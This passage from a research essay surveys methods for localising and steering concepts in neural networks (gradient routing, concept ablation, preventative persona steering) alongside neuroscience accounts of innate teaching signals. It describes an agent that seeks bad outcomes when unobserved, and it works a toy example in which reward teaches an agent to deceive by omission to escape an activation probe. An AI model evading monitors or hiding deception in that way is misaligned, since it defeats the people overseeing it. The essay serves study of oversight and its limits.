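where the multiplication applies to each entry separately and stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. Since the two parts always add up to h, the mask has no effect on what the network computes. During the backward pass, only the entries with m = 1 pass the gradient down to the weights that produced them.

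In the toy model, even a small output weight on the second coordinate let the concept spread there. A mask of (1, 0) on all examples with c = 1 blocks the gradient to the weight that writes into that coordinate, so the concept can't spread there. The mask doesn't prevent the concept from shrinking, however, because the output weights lie above the masked layer and can still grow. It also applies only to labeled examples.

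The experiments suggest that the effect extends to related words that were not labeled. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. At every position where the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass only through entry 0 of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, for which they had not restricted the gradient. Adding a single number to entry 0 made the model write about California. The residual stream normally has no preferred axes, so this result is direct evidence that training can put a concept at a location chosen beforehand.

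Gradient Routing uses the term "absorption" for this spread from labeled data to related unlabeled data. Training on the routed data builds units in the chosen region that are also useful for related data. Because the whole network takes part in every forward pass, those units reduce errors on the related unlabeled data, which weakens the training signal to form the same feature elsewhere. A competing method that gave each kind of text its own module did not show this effect when labels were incomplete.

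To test whether the knowledge was confined to its region, they trained a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model while routing 20 virology words to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those units, repaired the general damage with 32 steps of ordinary training, and retrained the model on two virology texts. Its loss on other virology texts remained 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation lowered the virology increase only to 0.17, so the deletion removed more than knowledge of those words. However, retraining eliminated most of the initial increase of 1.69.

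Another of their experiments closely resembles the gap between contrast data and a model's own outputs. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which the designers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't. The designers could tell the two apart only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the designers could check and to seek out nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

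Gradient routing instead used each checked episode to update one of two modules, depending on which square the agent had reached, and used unchecked episodes to update the whole network. The researchers then ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5 percent of squares under oversight, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30 percent. The agent still had the information it needed to behave differently when unobserved, but routing had separated the two behaviors well enough for the researchers to switch one off.

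Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing avoids Goodhart's law because it doesn't change the objective, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding a feature. This holds as long as developers only delete or monitor the region. Penalizing the region's activity would restore the incentive to hide the feature, but Cloud and colleagues did not test such a penalty. Gradient routing also made the story model worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to how much data they routed, and the results were sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask. The method works best when applied from the start of pretraining, which rules out the usual shortcut of starting from a finished model.

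### Changing the activations while the model trains

Developers who fine-tune a finished model can intervene in its activations during training and take the intervention away afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) removes an unwanted concept's direction v, scaled to length 1, while the model learns:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Later layers then receive nothing along v, and the backward gradient also loses its component along v. Fine-tuning therefore can't strengthen the concept in that direction or train later layers to use it there.

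Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning. Suppose that fitting the fine-tuning data requires activations 3 units further along a direction for flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 3 units. If the developer adds 2 units at every step, the loss is lowest when the weights supply only 1, and only that 1 unit remains when the developer stops adding. If the developer added all 3 units, training would not push the weights to supply any.

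The directions come from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. In a follow-up that September, Chen and Arditi recommended adding the vectors during fine-tuning because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changed. They fine-tuned three models on data showing one trait or the other, which raised the trait's expression from between 4 and 34 percent to between 89 and 100 percent. Then they repeated the fine-tuning while adding the vector at one layer, with strengths up to 3. They also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench:

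| Model | Trait in the data | Trait expression at strength 3 | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
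| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering reduced the traits much less than the simple arithmetic would suggest. Only Llama's sycophancy fell below half. One direction at one layer probably supplied only part of the change needed to fit the training data, so the weights learned the rest. Accuracy on MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, which supports Chen and Arditi's reason for preferring the method.

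Adding the hallucination vector also cut compliance with harmful requests by 39 to 85 points. Most of the drop occurred at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the models still hallucinated more than 96 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on fabricated answers had evidently weakened the models' refusals, since Llama complied with 61 percent of harmful requests after it but only 8 percent after training on sycophancy. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this damage. If so, the vector may have supplied a general willingness to answer anything, so fine-tuning no longer had to build it into the weights.

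The side effect was welcome here, but it wasn't always. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B for sycophancy, its compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent, while its score on a third benchmark improved. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The large ones show that a vector labeled with one trait can affect much more than that trait, which matters for any objective that rewards or penalizes a direction based on its label.

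*VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors to vary the model's behavior during reinforcement learning with GRPO. Training can then reinforce the version of the behavior that the reward favors, making it part of the weights. Ordinary sampling doesn't produce this variety if the model almost never shows the wanted behavior on its own.

### When the model has somewhere else to go

Nanda, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, says only that it "seems to somewhat work". He expects it to work because, when the model has an acceptable alternative, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution worse than that alternative.

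He expects such methods to work best for shaping how a model generalizes. His example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Suppose a model can reach a loss of 0.10 by becoming malicious in general and 0.12 by learning only to write insecure code. Ordinary training favors general malice by only 0.02, so an intervention that makes malice slightly harder to use is enough to favor the narrow solution, even if a thorough search could find a way around the intervention. If the only alternative to general malice were leaving the task unlearned, at a loss of 2.0, the intervention would have to overcome a difference in loss nearly a hundred times as large.

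The toy model behaves the same way. When the first coordinate is projected out and only deception can solve the task, the model outputs 0 instead of 1. Training to reduce this error rebuilds the concept in the second coordinate as soon as that coordinate has a nonzero output weight. If an honest feature could lower the task loss just as well, the error and the pressure to rebuild the concept would both shrink as the honest feature grew.

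The preventative steering experiments were a hard case by this standard. The fine-tuning data consisted of sycophantic or fabricated answers, so the model could not fit the data without showing the trait, and the weights had to learn whatever part of the trait the vector did not supply. Lying for reward may often be just as hard. When users prefer a confident falsehood and the model doesn't know the truth, no honest answer gets as much reward, so an anchor or a projection has to withstand the training pressure from the whole difference in reward.

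## How innate signals could supervise concepts the brain has learned

Refitting keeps a probe accurate while a model changes, but someone has to keep supplying labeled examples. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that animals are born with a source of labels. His online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, begun in 2022 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), describes innate circuits that send a signal when something important happens, such as a blow to the face. A learning circuit then finds whatever cortical activity tends to precede the signal, so the innate circuits never have to locate a concept in the cortex. This is compatible with Turner's argument that the genome cannot specify where a learned concept will end up, because the genome only has to wire the signal to the learning circuit.

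### A predictor that learns from an innate signal

In *Two subsystems*, the third part of the series, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region starts out with useful content. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He holds that its outputs are useless at birth and improve only with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the genome specifies particular reactions, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

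Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns occur in its input, while the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, applies fixed rules to the same scene. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a diving bird, so mice evolved a detector for such shapes that is connected to a circuit for running away. Turner's argument implies that this detector must be outside the cortex.

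*The short-term predictor*, the fourth part, describes the link between the two subsystems. A predictor has three connections:

- context, the cortical activity it can read, which corresponds to h;
- output, its current prediction;
- supervisor, the innate teaching signal s, which arrives a moment later and gives the value that the output should have had.

In Byrnes's example, a golfer hears "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him. When innate circuits detect the blow, synapses grow stronger from the context neurons that fired just before it. After enough repetitions, the shout alone makes him flinch. The context can include learned concepts that no innate sensor could detect, such as "I am playing golf". It can also include any amount of irrelevant activity without affecting what is learned.

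The predictor's input weights change throughout life, but its output always uses the same genetically specified line. An innate reaction can therefore attach to that line and respond to a learned concept wherever the cortex encodes it. The predictor works like a probe that is continually refitted using labels from the senses.

### Following a concept that moves

Byrnes describes the learning in words. A simple formula for it is the delta rule, which engineers have used since 1960:

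Δw = η(s − w·h)h

Here w·h is the prediction, s − w·h is the error and η is the learning rate. The rule changes only the weights of active units, in proportion to the error.

Suppose the cortex at first encodes a concept in unit 1, so that h = (1, 0) whenever the concept is present, and the predictor has learned w = (1, 0). Further learning then moves the concept to unit 2, so that h = (0, 1). The prediction falls from 1 to 0, just as a frozen probe's score would. But the innate sensor still detects some occurrences of the concept, and each time it sends s = 1. With η = 0.25, the weight on unit 2 recovers:

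| Labeled event | Prediction before | Error | Weight on unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Each event removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the weight after n events is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. No part of the system has to detect that the concept has moved.

But the old weight on unit 1 stays at 1, because the rule doesn't change the weights of inactive units. If the cortex later uses unit 1 for something else, the predictor will respond to that too, until new errors reduce the weight.

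### Why the signal has to switch off

The innate sensor responds only to sensory input. Suppose it sends s = 0 when an animal remembers or imagines the concept without sensing it. Unit 2 is still active, so the error is 0 − 0.90 and a single update cuts the weight from 0.90 to 0.675. If the animal thinks about the concept three times for every time it encounters it, the weight eventually fluctuates around 0.25. The predictor would lose its response to thoughts and memories, although its main purpose is to respond to them.

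The remedy is a gate g that is 1 when the sensor has real evidence and 0 when it does not:

Δw = ηg(s − w·h)h

Byrnes builds an equivalent of this gate into his model in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*. His example is a predictor that signals the gut to make digestive enzymes. Most of the time, the innate circuit is in what he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", where it copies the predictor's output and sends it back as the teaching signal. If the context has not changed, the error is zero and the predictor does not update. In "override mode", the circuit bases the signal on its own evidence. It forces production up when food arrives and enzymes are short, and down when production has gone on for a long time without food. The predictor settles where the two kinds of override balance.

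Deferring also allows predictions of events further in the future. If the context changes while the innate circuit defers, the newer prediction becomes the target for the older one. This is close to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning for estimating future rewards. For example, someone who goes upstairs for a sweater is still cold on the stairs, but having the plan already leads the brain to predict warmth. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem defers to that prediction until the sweater is on.

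The downward overrides matter too. Suppose the sensor detects the concept only outdoors, and a third unit encodes "outdoors". The concept unit and the outdoors unit then share the credit, each ending with a weight of 0.5, and the predictor responds at half strength when the animal is outdoors and the concept is absent. Labeled events indoors would help separate the two units, but without them the predictor can unlearn this response only from outdoor events with s = 0. So the gate must open when the concept is absent and close when the concept is present but the sensor can't detect it, which is hard for a fixed circuit.

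Byrnes's account of social feelings depends on the same gate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he asks how an innate reaction could respond to another person's state. His example is a predictor for cringing that learns from blows to one's own stomach. The cortical pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so the predictor also responds, more weakly, when someone else is punched. Innate circuits could then use the weak response as evidence of what the other person feels. Byrnes calls this response a transient empathetic simulation, and notes that it could lead to spite or envy as easily as kindness.

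Suppose three units represent "punch", "me" and "him". A punch that lands on the observer has h = (1, 1, 0), and training on such punches brings the first two weights to 0.5. A punch that lands on another man has h = (1, 0, 1), so it produces a response of 0.5. Without a gate, that response soon disappears, because the observer feels no blow. This makes s = 0, and one update halves the response to 0.25. With enough examples of both kinds, the predictor learns to respond fully to punches that land on the observer and not at all to those that land on the other man.

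Byrnes acknowledges the problem in a footnote. His preferred solution is another predictor that learns from innate cues to fire when a person is paying attention to someone else. When it fires, the innate circuit withholds the error. This predictor would also be learned, and its mistakes would gradually train the empathy away.

### What is established and what is conjecture

Neuroscience strongly supports some of these components. The superior colliculus processes vision separately from the cortex, and small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control hunger and, in rodents, several social behaviors. Neuroscientists widely accept that the cerebellum learns from error signals, an idea from around 1970, although they disagree about what the errors measure. Infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally, according to a 1982 study that Byrnes mentions in a discussion under *The short-term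 predictor*, so the lower brain can run at least some complex behavior without the cortex.

In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed essentially the delta rule to explain an effect called blocking. If a noise already predicts a shock, and experimenters then present a light with the noise before the same shock, animals learn little about the light. Under the rule, the light's weight does not grow because the noise has already reduced the error to zero.

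The larger claims are conjecture. Nobody has shown that more than 90 percent of the brain starts with useless outputs. A commenter under the same post doubted this claim, citing newborn opossums, which climb into the mother's pouch and find a teat after 11 to 13 days of gestation. Byrnes thought the brainstem could control this behavior, perhaps by following a smell. He added that his main conclusions would hold even if the learning regions had some prewired connections. That seems right, since a concept learned later would still need a teaching signal.

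Byrnes also proposes that parts of the amygdala and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, contain dozens to hundreds of predictors, each with its own innate teaching signal for something like goosebumps or the stress hormone cortisol. He cites a 2023 study in which two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins responded in different situations and connected to different targets. This finding fits the proposal but doesn't show what trained the neurons. Byrnes says his evidence on this point is not very solid either way. In 2024, he removed much of his earlier discussion of the anatomy as incorrect and dropped one argument about dopamine after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him.

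Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the overall picture a "remarkable synthesis". Its author had argued since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, so this praise comes from someone who already held a similar view, and it doesn't replace a test.

### Newborns and faces

An innate signal can label faces only if something outside the learned cortex detects them first. There is fairly good evidence that human infants have such a detector. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved head-shaped patterns past 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face than to follow scrambled features or a blank outline.

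*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a replication with 24 newborns in their first hour of life. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she moved a pattern sideways at about five degrees per second. She saw only the identical backs of the patterns, so she did not know which one she was holding. The babies' eyes followed a face for 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank for 21. Scrambling the features thus reduced tracking by 8 degrees, and removing them reduced it by a further 19.

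Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the finding in a second maternity hospital (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*). At least one later study failed to find the preference.

Results from older babies had seemed to contradict this, because one-month-olds showed no preference when researchers measured how long they looked at a stationary picture. Johnson and Morton's group gave infants both this test and a tracking test, in which the babies sat in a slowly rotating chair and had to turn their heads to keep the picture in view.

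| Age | Following a pattern | Looking at a stationary pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Face followed furthest | – |
| 5 weeks | Face followed furthest | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Longest at the face |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Shortest at the face |

A single mechanism would have trouble explaining why one ability fades as the other appears, so Morton and Johnson proposed two. CONSPEC, named after conspecifics, or members of the same species, is present at birth and contains rough information about how a face is arranged. CONLERN learns what faces look like and begins to influence looking at around two months. Later versions of the theory place CONSPEC below the cortex, and *Fast Detector/First Responder* points out that the cortex is still immature at birth, so lower structures probably control where a newborn looks.

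Newborns might have learned the preference quickly, since even a nine-minute-old has seen something. But the delivery staff in the 1975 study wore partial face masks, and the preference did not grow with age. In a group of 41 newborns between 20 and 126 minutes old, it was slightly weaker in older babies, though the correlation of −0.20 could easily be chance. Some animals provide a cleaner test because experimenters can raise them without letting them see a face. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns.

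The newborns detect a crude pattern. *Newborns' preference for faces* (2002) found that the preference depends on the pattern having more features in its upper half than in its lower half. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, and that by three months only the preference for faces remains. Morton and Johnson found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted babies far more than their standard face did. Researchers still dispute whether evolution shaped the bias specifically for faces, and *Face perception and processing in early infancy* discusses explanations based on general properties of the visual system.

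The experiments support the existence of a detector but provide little evidence about a teaching signal. In Morton and Johnson's theory, the innate mechanism turns the baby's eyes toward faces, which gives the cortex more examples of faces but doesn't label them. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson only for the claim that the brainstem draws attention to faces. A cortex that learns patterns from whatever it sees could become expert at faces in this way without receiving any error signal from subcortical regions.

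### Imprinting in birds

Soon after hatching, chicks and goslings imprint on a conspicuous moving object, normally their mother, and follow it. As an exercise, Byrnes sketches how this might work. A young goose has a predictor for "mother" that reads its learned visual activity. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly like a mother and sends s = 1. After this window, the error stays at zero, so the predictor keeps whatever it has learned. Its output then supplies a reward for being near the mother. The detector must be crude, since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes says he has not read enough about imprinting to know whether the sketch is correct.

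Experiments on chicks support the distinction between an innate bias and a learned preference. Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe, in *Predispositions and Preferences* (1984), exposed chicks to either a red box or a stuffed hen-like jungle fowl. Damage to one region of the forebrain severely reduced the later preference for the box but largely spared the preference for the fowl. Evidently the chicks needed that region to learn a preference for an arbitrary object, while an existing bias toward the shape of a hen depended on another part of the brain. Morton and Johnson modeled their account of infants on this work.

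Like the studies of babies, the chick experiments show two processes but not how one affects the other. The innate bias may produce a teaching signal, or it may only bring the chick close enough to the hen to learn from looking at her. A commenter under Byrnes's post recalled studies by the psychologist Eckhard Hess in which goslings that had to run more during the sensitive period later followed more strongly. If learning depends on the animal's effort, a visual detector cannot be the only thing controlling it.

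### Teaching signals in owls and in fear learning

The barn owl provides much more direct evidence. An owl locates a sound partly by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears, and neurons in its midbrain form a map of auditory space. The owl has to learn which time differences correspond to which directions, because this depends on the size of its head, which changes as it grows. In *Visual Instruction of the Neural Map of Auditory Space in the Developing Optic Tectum* (1991), Eric Knudsen and Michael Brainard raised young owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Over several weeks, the auditory map moved until it matched the shifted visual map. Vision supplied the target for learning, so the owls ended up with a wrong map of sounds.

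Later experiments traced the signal to the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. In *The Optic Tectum Controls Visually Guided Adaptive Plasticity in the Owl's Auditory Space Map*, Peter Hyde and Knudsen (2002) destroyed a small part of the tectum. The corresponding part of the auditory map stopped adapting to prisms, while the rest kept adapting.

The teaching signal also reaches the learning circuit only when another circuit allows it to pass, as the gated formula requires. Neurons in the owl's auditory map normally show no response to light. In *Gated Visual Input to the Central Auditory System* (2002), Yoram Gutfreund, Weimin Zheng and Knudsen reported that strong visual responses appeared among these neurons when they blocked inhibition in the optic tectum. But the auditory map is in a predictable place, and neighboring neurons in it represent neighboring directions.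 The experiments do not test whether a predictor can find a concept at an unpredictable place in the cortex.

Fear learning comes closer to that. A rat that hears a tone before each of several mild shocks soon freezes at the tone, and the lateral amygdala is essential for this learning. In *Neural Substrates for Expectation-Modulated Fear Learning in the Amygdala and Periaqueductal Gray*, Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the lateral amygdala and the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem region involved in pain. The neurons responded strongly to unexpected shocks and less to shocks the tone had come to predict, much as s − w·h shrinks when the prediction improves. Temporarily inactivating the periaqueductal gray weakened the amygdala's response to shocks and impaired learning.

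In a related experiment, Johansen, Hamanaka and colleagues (2010) replaced the shock with light that directly activated amygdala neurons while rats heard a tone (*Optical Activation of Lateral Amygdala Pyramidal Cells Instructs Associative Fear Learning*). The rats later froze at the tone, although they had never received a shock with it. So activity in these cells can at least partly serve as a teaching signal.

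The rat experiments are the best support for Byrnes's proposal among the cases here, since they involve an innate signal, a route through the brainstem and a circuit that learns from the error. But a tone is a simple stimulus, and the auditory system represents pitch in an orderly way. The experiments don't show how well the same circuit would track an abstract concept whose location in the brain changes.

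### From a motion cue to hands and gaze

One innate cue can sometimes supply labels for a series of concepts. *From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a computer model that learned to recognize hands and gaze direction from ordinary videos without human labels. Infants learn both early, even though hands are small, constantly change shape and do not stand out in the statistics of a scene.

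The model began with a detector for what its designers call mover events, in which a moving region of the image touches a stationary one and the stationary one then moves or changes. Most things that behave this way in a home are hands. The detector needs no information about what a hand looks like, so it is simple enough to be innate, and there is evidence that infants are sensitive to such events. The learning then proceeded in steps:

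1. Mover events labeled image regions as probable hands.
2. The model learned the appearance of those regions, mostly hands that were grasping something.
3. It also learned where hands lie relative to the face and arms, which let it find hands in other poses and add them as new examples.
4. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so each mover event also showed where the person was looking. The model used these directions as labels for the appearance of the face.

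After training, the model could estimate where a person in a still image was looking. It learned better from mover events than from the other cues the researchers tried.

The model shows that crude labels can be enough when their errors are unsystematic and the learned patterns are consistent, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way. It also relied on a chain of regularities, from contact to hands and from hands to gaze, that someone found by thinking about the problem. A concept such as deception may have no equally convenient cue.

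### Drift in the brain

All of this matters more because concepts may not stay where the brain first put them. Recordings over several weeks show that many neural representations move even when behavior is stable, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed individual neurons in mice running through a virtual maze they had already learned. On any one day, most neurons had a steady relation to the task. Over weeks, many neurons gained or lost that relation, while the mice performed as well as before.

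Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues effectively ran a frozen-probe experiment in *Representational Drift in Primary Olfactory Cortex* (2021). They recorded the same neurons in mice for weeks and trained a linear classifier to identify odors from the first day's activity. After 32 days, its accuracy was close to chance, although the activity on any given day still distinguished the odors. Pairing an odor with a shock did not slow the drift. Daily exposure to an odor did, but the drift sped up again when the exposure stopped.

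A downstream circuit with fixed weights would therefore lose track of at least some smells within about a month. Whether a predictor with an innate teaching signal could keep up depends on how far the representation turns between labels. Suppose it turns by an angle θ in a new direction each time, and then the predictor gets one label. With the delta rule, the response just before each label settles at

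η cos θ / (1 − (1 − η) cos θ).

With η = 0.25, this gives 0.94 for turns of 10 degrees and 0.62 for turns of 30 degrees. A concept stays readable if the animal encounters it often, but otherwise becomes less readable over time.

In *Stable Task Information from an Unstable Neural Population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) used recordings from the same brain region as the maze study to estimate whether real neurons could compensate for drift. The drift disrupted a linear readout far less than random changes would have, but it still degraded a fixed readout over time. They calculated that the changes in synaptic strength needed to compensate were biologically plausible, and that a readout updated by a simple local learning rule could track the animal's behavior for many days. Such a rule needs a reliable error signal, which an innate circuit could provide for pain or food but not for most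 concepts.

Alternatively, a readout could correct itself. In *Self-Healing Codes* (2022), Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary simulated readout neurons that received no external error signal. If many input neurons carry the same information and only a few change at a time, the rest still activate the readout. Synapses between neurons that fire together ordinarily strengthen, so the readout comes to respond to the changed neurons too. This works only while the changes are gradual and the code is redundant.

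In Byrnes's imprinting sketch, the error stays at zero after the sensitive period, which freezes the predictor. A commenter objected that if the goose's visual representations keep changing, the predictor should slowly stop recognizing the mother. Byrnes thought this might not be a problem in practice, because new learning seems to overwrite old learning less in brains than in artificial networks. If it is a problem, he saw no easy fix without an independent source of truth. He imagined a rule that treats any response above 95 percent as a certain sighting of the mother and trains the predictor on it. He said the predictor might then keep tracking the real mother, or might gradually come to respond to patterns in noise.

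The toy example shows another way that rule can fail. If the predictor starts out perfect and the concept turns 5 degrees between sightings, the response never falls below 0.98, so the predictor can track the concept indefinitely. With turns of 10 degrees, the response falls slightly each time, reaching 0.949 at the seventh turn. From then on no sighting passes the threshold, the predictor stops learning, and after 20 more turns the response is about 0.70. A single label from an innate sensor would restart learning, but in the sketch the sensor has permanently stopped sending labels. Byrnes suggested that by then the adolescent goose might rely on a different mechanism, such as a preference for familiar geese.

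### How far innate labels reach

Innate sensors respond to simple cues such as pain, taste, a rough shape or a kind of motion. As Byrnes points out, the brainstem has no access to concepts like debt, popularity or soy sauce unless some route connects them to such a cue. Nobody has traced that route for most of what people care about.

Learned predictions could correct a crude innate label, as in Byrnes's sketch of a small child's fear of strangers. Innate cues that an adult is near trigger fear by default, and the child's predictors learn to predict fear around this person. If the adult stays and nothing bad happens, other predictors start to predict that it is time to play. The innate circuit uses their prediction as evidence and sends "relaxed" as the new teaching signal. By the third visit, the child expects to enjoy the person's company. But because the circuit relies on learned predictions,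 it will sometimes act on mistaken ones, and its teaching signal is no longer fully independent of the predictors it trains.

The predictor has to generalize to cases the sensor cannot detect. A parent who learns by telephone that their child is ill sees no face and hears no crying. If the news triggers an innate reaction, the predictor has extended what it learned from visible distress to a belief about someone far away, and no sensor can confirm or correct that extension. Whether the predictor generalizes correctly depends on how the cortex arranges its concepts, especially whether "my child is ill" overlaps more with "my child is crying in front of me" than with "somebody is talking about an illness". Both kinds of overlap are compatible with every labeled event, so the labels cannot determine how the predictor generalizes.

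Byrnes gives four reasons to think that people's social reactions work through empathetic simulations. The idea seems plausible to him from introspection, his model produces the simulations automatically, he can think of no other way to build most social instincts, and he believes he is close to a worked example for the wish to be liked. None of these reasons is experimental evidence. The owl and fear studies show that brains use teaching signals, but testing the social case directly would require recording the supposed signal while a person or animal learns about someone else's feelings, then blocking it to see whether the learning stops.

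## Whether separating beliefs from desires prevents evasion

Byrnes argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) that if innate circuits can attach a reaction to a learned concept, the brain already does something close to training on its own internals. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, but also when they merely believe that a friend far away is suffering. No sense organ detects the distant friend's state, so the reward must depend on activity inside the brain's learned model of the world.

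*Social drives 1* explains why evolution would favor such a reward. An innate circuit can detect a big spider in view, but not one nearby but out of sight. If the brain punished only the sight of the spider, a frightened person could stop the punishment by closing their eyes.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training a language model on a readout of its own activations is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect any problematic thought. But he claims that the brain's design avoids the most obvious way such training could fail.

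### Two learning rules

The argument depends on the difference between expecting something and wanting it. In Byrnes's model, beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain, and prediction errors update beliefs while rewards update desires. *Valence & Beliefs*, from an earlier series of his, gives the example of someone who would love to find their wallet full of cash but opens it, sees that it is empty and believes it. If reward trained beliefs directly, people might spend all day opening their wallets and expecting money each time.

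In the notation used so far, the two rules are roughly:

- beliefs: Δθ = −η∇(prediction error)
- desires: Δv = η(R − v·h)h

Here θ stands for the weights that produce the activations h, v for the weights that turn h into a judgment of how good a thought seems, and R for the reward, which includes the penalty −λp. The reward appears only in the second rule. The moved, shrunk and shifted versions of the toy model all require changes to θ, so the penalty cannot drive any of them. Byrnes sums this up as "The loop doesn't close." Prediction keeps changing θ, so drift continues, but it is no longer biased toward lowering the probe score.

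Adding a probe score to a language model's reward doesn't separate beliefs from desires, because the reward still updates the weights that produce the activations. Wong and colleagues saw this in their runs, where scores fell on identical text.

The argument applies to any kind of probe. Byrnes allows anything that turns activations into a number, even a team of researchers who pause the system for a week after every step and rate its scheming from 0 to 10.

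### Desire as a weighted sum

Byrnes simplifies desire to v·h. In *Valence & Normativity*, he treats a thought as a set of pieces, each with a valence, or how good or bad it seems. The whole thought's valence is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of its pieces. For example, someone who imagines a teddy bear on their bed combines the valences of that bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. Desire then has the same mathematical form as a linear probe, but it is trained with rewards instead of labels.

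The linear rule has obvious counterexamples, such as people enjoying the thought of an enemy's defeat even though it includes the enemy they hate. In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote this part of the essay to limit the rule to the brain's learned guess at a thought's valence, which innate drives can override. He counts compassion among these drives, so the rule describes what a person learns from compassion's rewards but not how compassion produces them.

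### The correction of 13 February

Byrnes soon qualified his claim that the loop doesn't close. In a note dated 13 February 2026, which credits Rhys Gould for discussion, he considers a system that can deceive in two ways, only one of which triggers the probe. Prediction errors neither create the undetected method nor push the system toward it. But if the system happens to try that method, reward makes it more frequent. A plan that only partly evades the probe may also earn slightly more reward, so the system can reach full evasion in small steps.

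A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Let λ be 1, and suppose an agent can tell the truth, state a falsehood or leave out the key fact:

| Plan | Active pieces | Task reward | Probe score | Total reward | Relative to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falsehood | "misled user", "false statement" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Omission | "misled user", "omission" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

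At first the agent tries only truth and falsehood. The weights start at zero, and the rule for desires splits the −0.4 equally, so "misled user" and "false statement" each get a weight of −0.2. The untried omission also scores −0.2, because it shares "misled user" with the falsehood. Linear desires therefore give some protection, since punishing one kind of deception makes related kinds unattractive too.

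A single accidental omission removes that protection. It brings a reward of +0.4 where the agent expected −0.2, an error of 0.6. With η = 0.25, one update raises the weight on "misled user" to −0.05 and the weight on "omission" to 0.15. These sum to 0.10, so the agent prefers omission to honesty. If it keeps experiencing both kinds of deception, the weights settle at 0 for "misled user", −0.4 for "false statement" and +0.4 for "omission". The agent becomes averse to false statements but indifferent to misleading people, even though the probe's readings of the three plans never changed.

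Byrnes still considers this design much less obviously doomed than training a language model on its internals, because reward can't directly create new evasions in the belief system. How much that helps depends on how many evasions the system can already represent. A model trained on a large share of human writing has presumably been exposed to most of the ways people mislead each other. If it accidentally tries one that goes undetected in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000.

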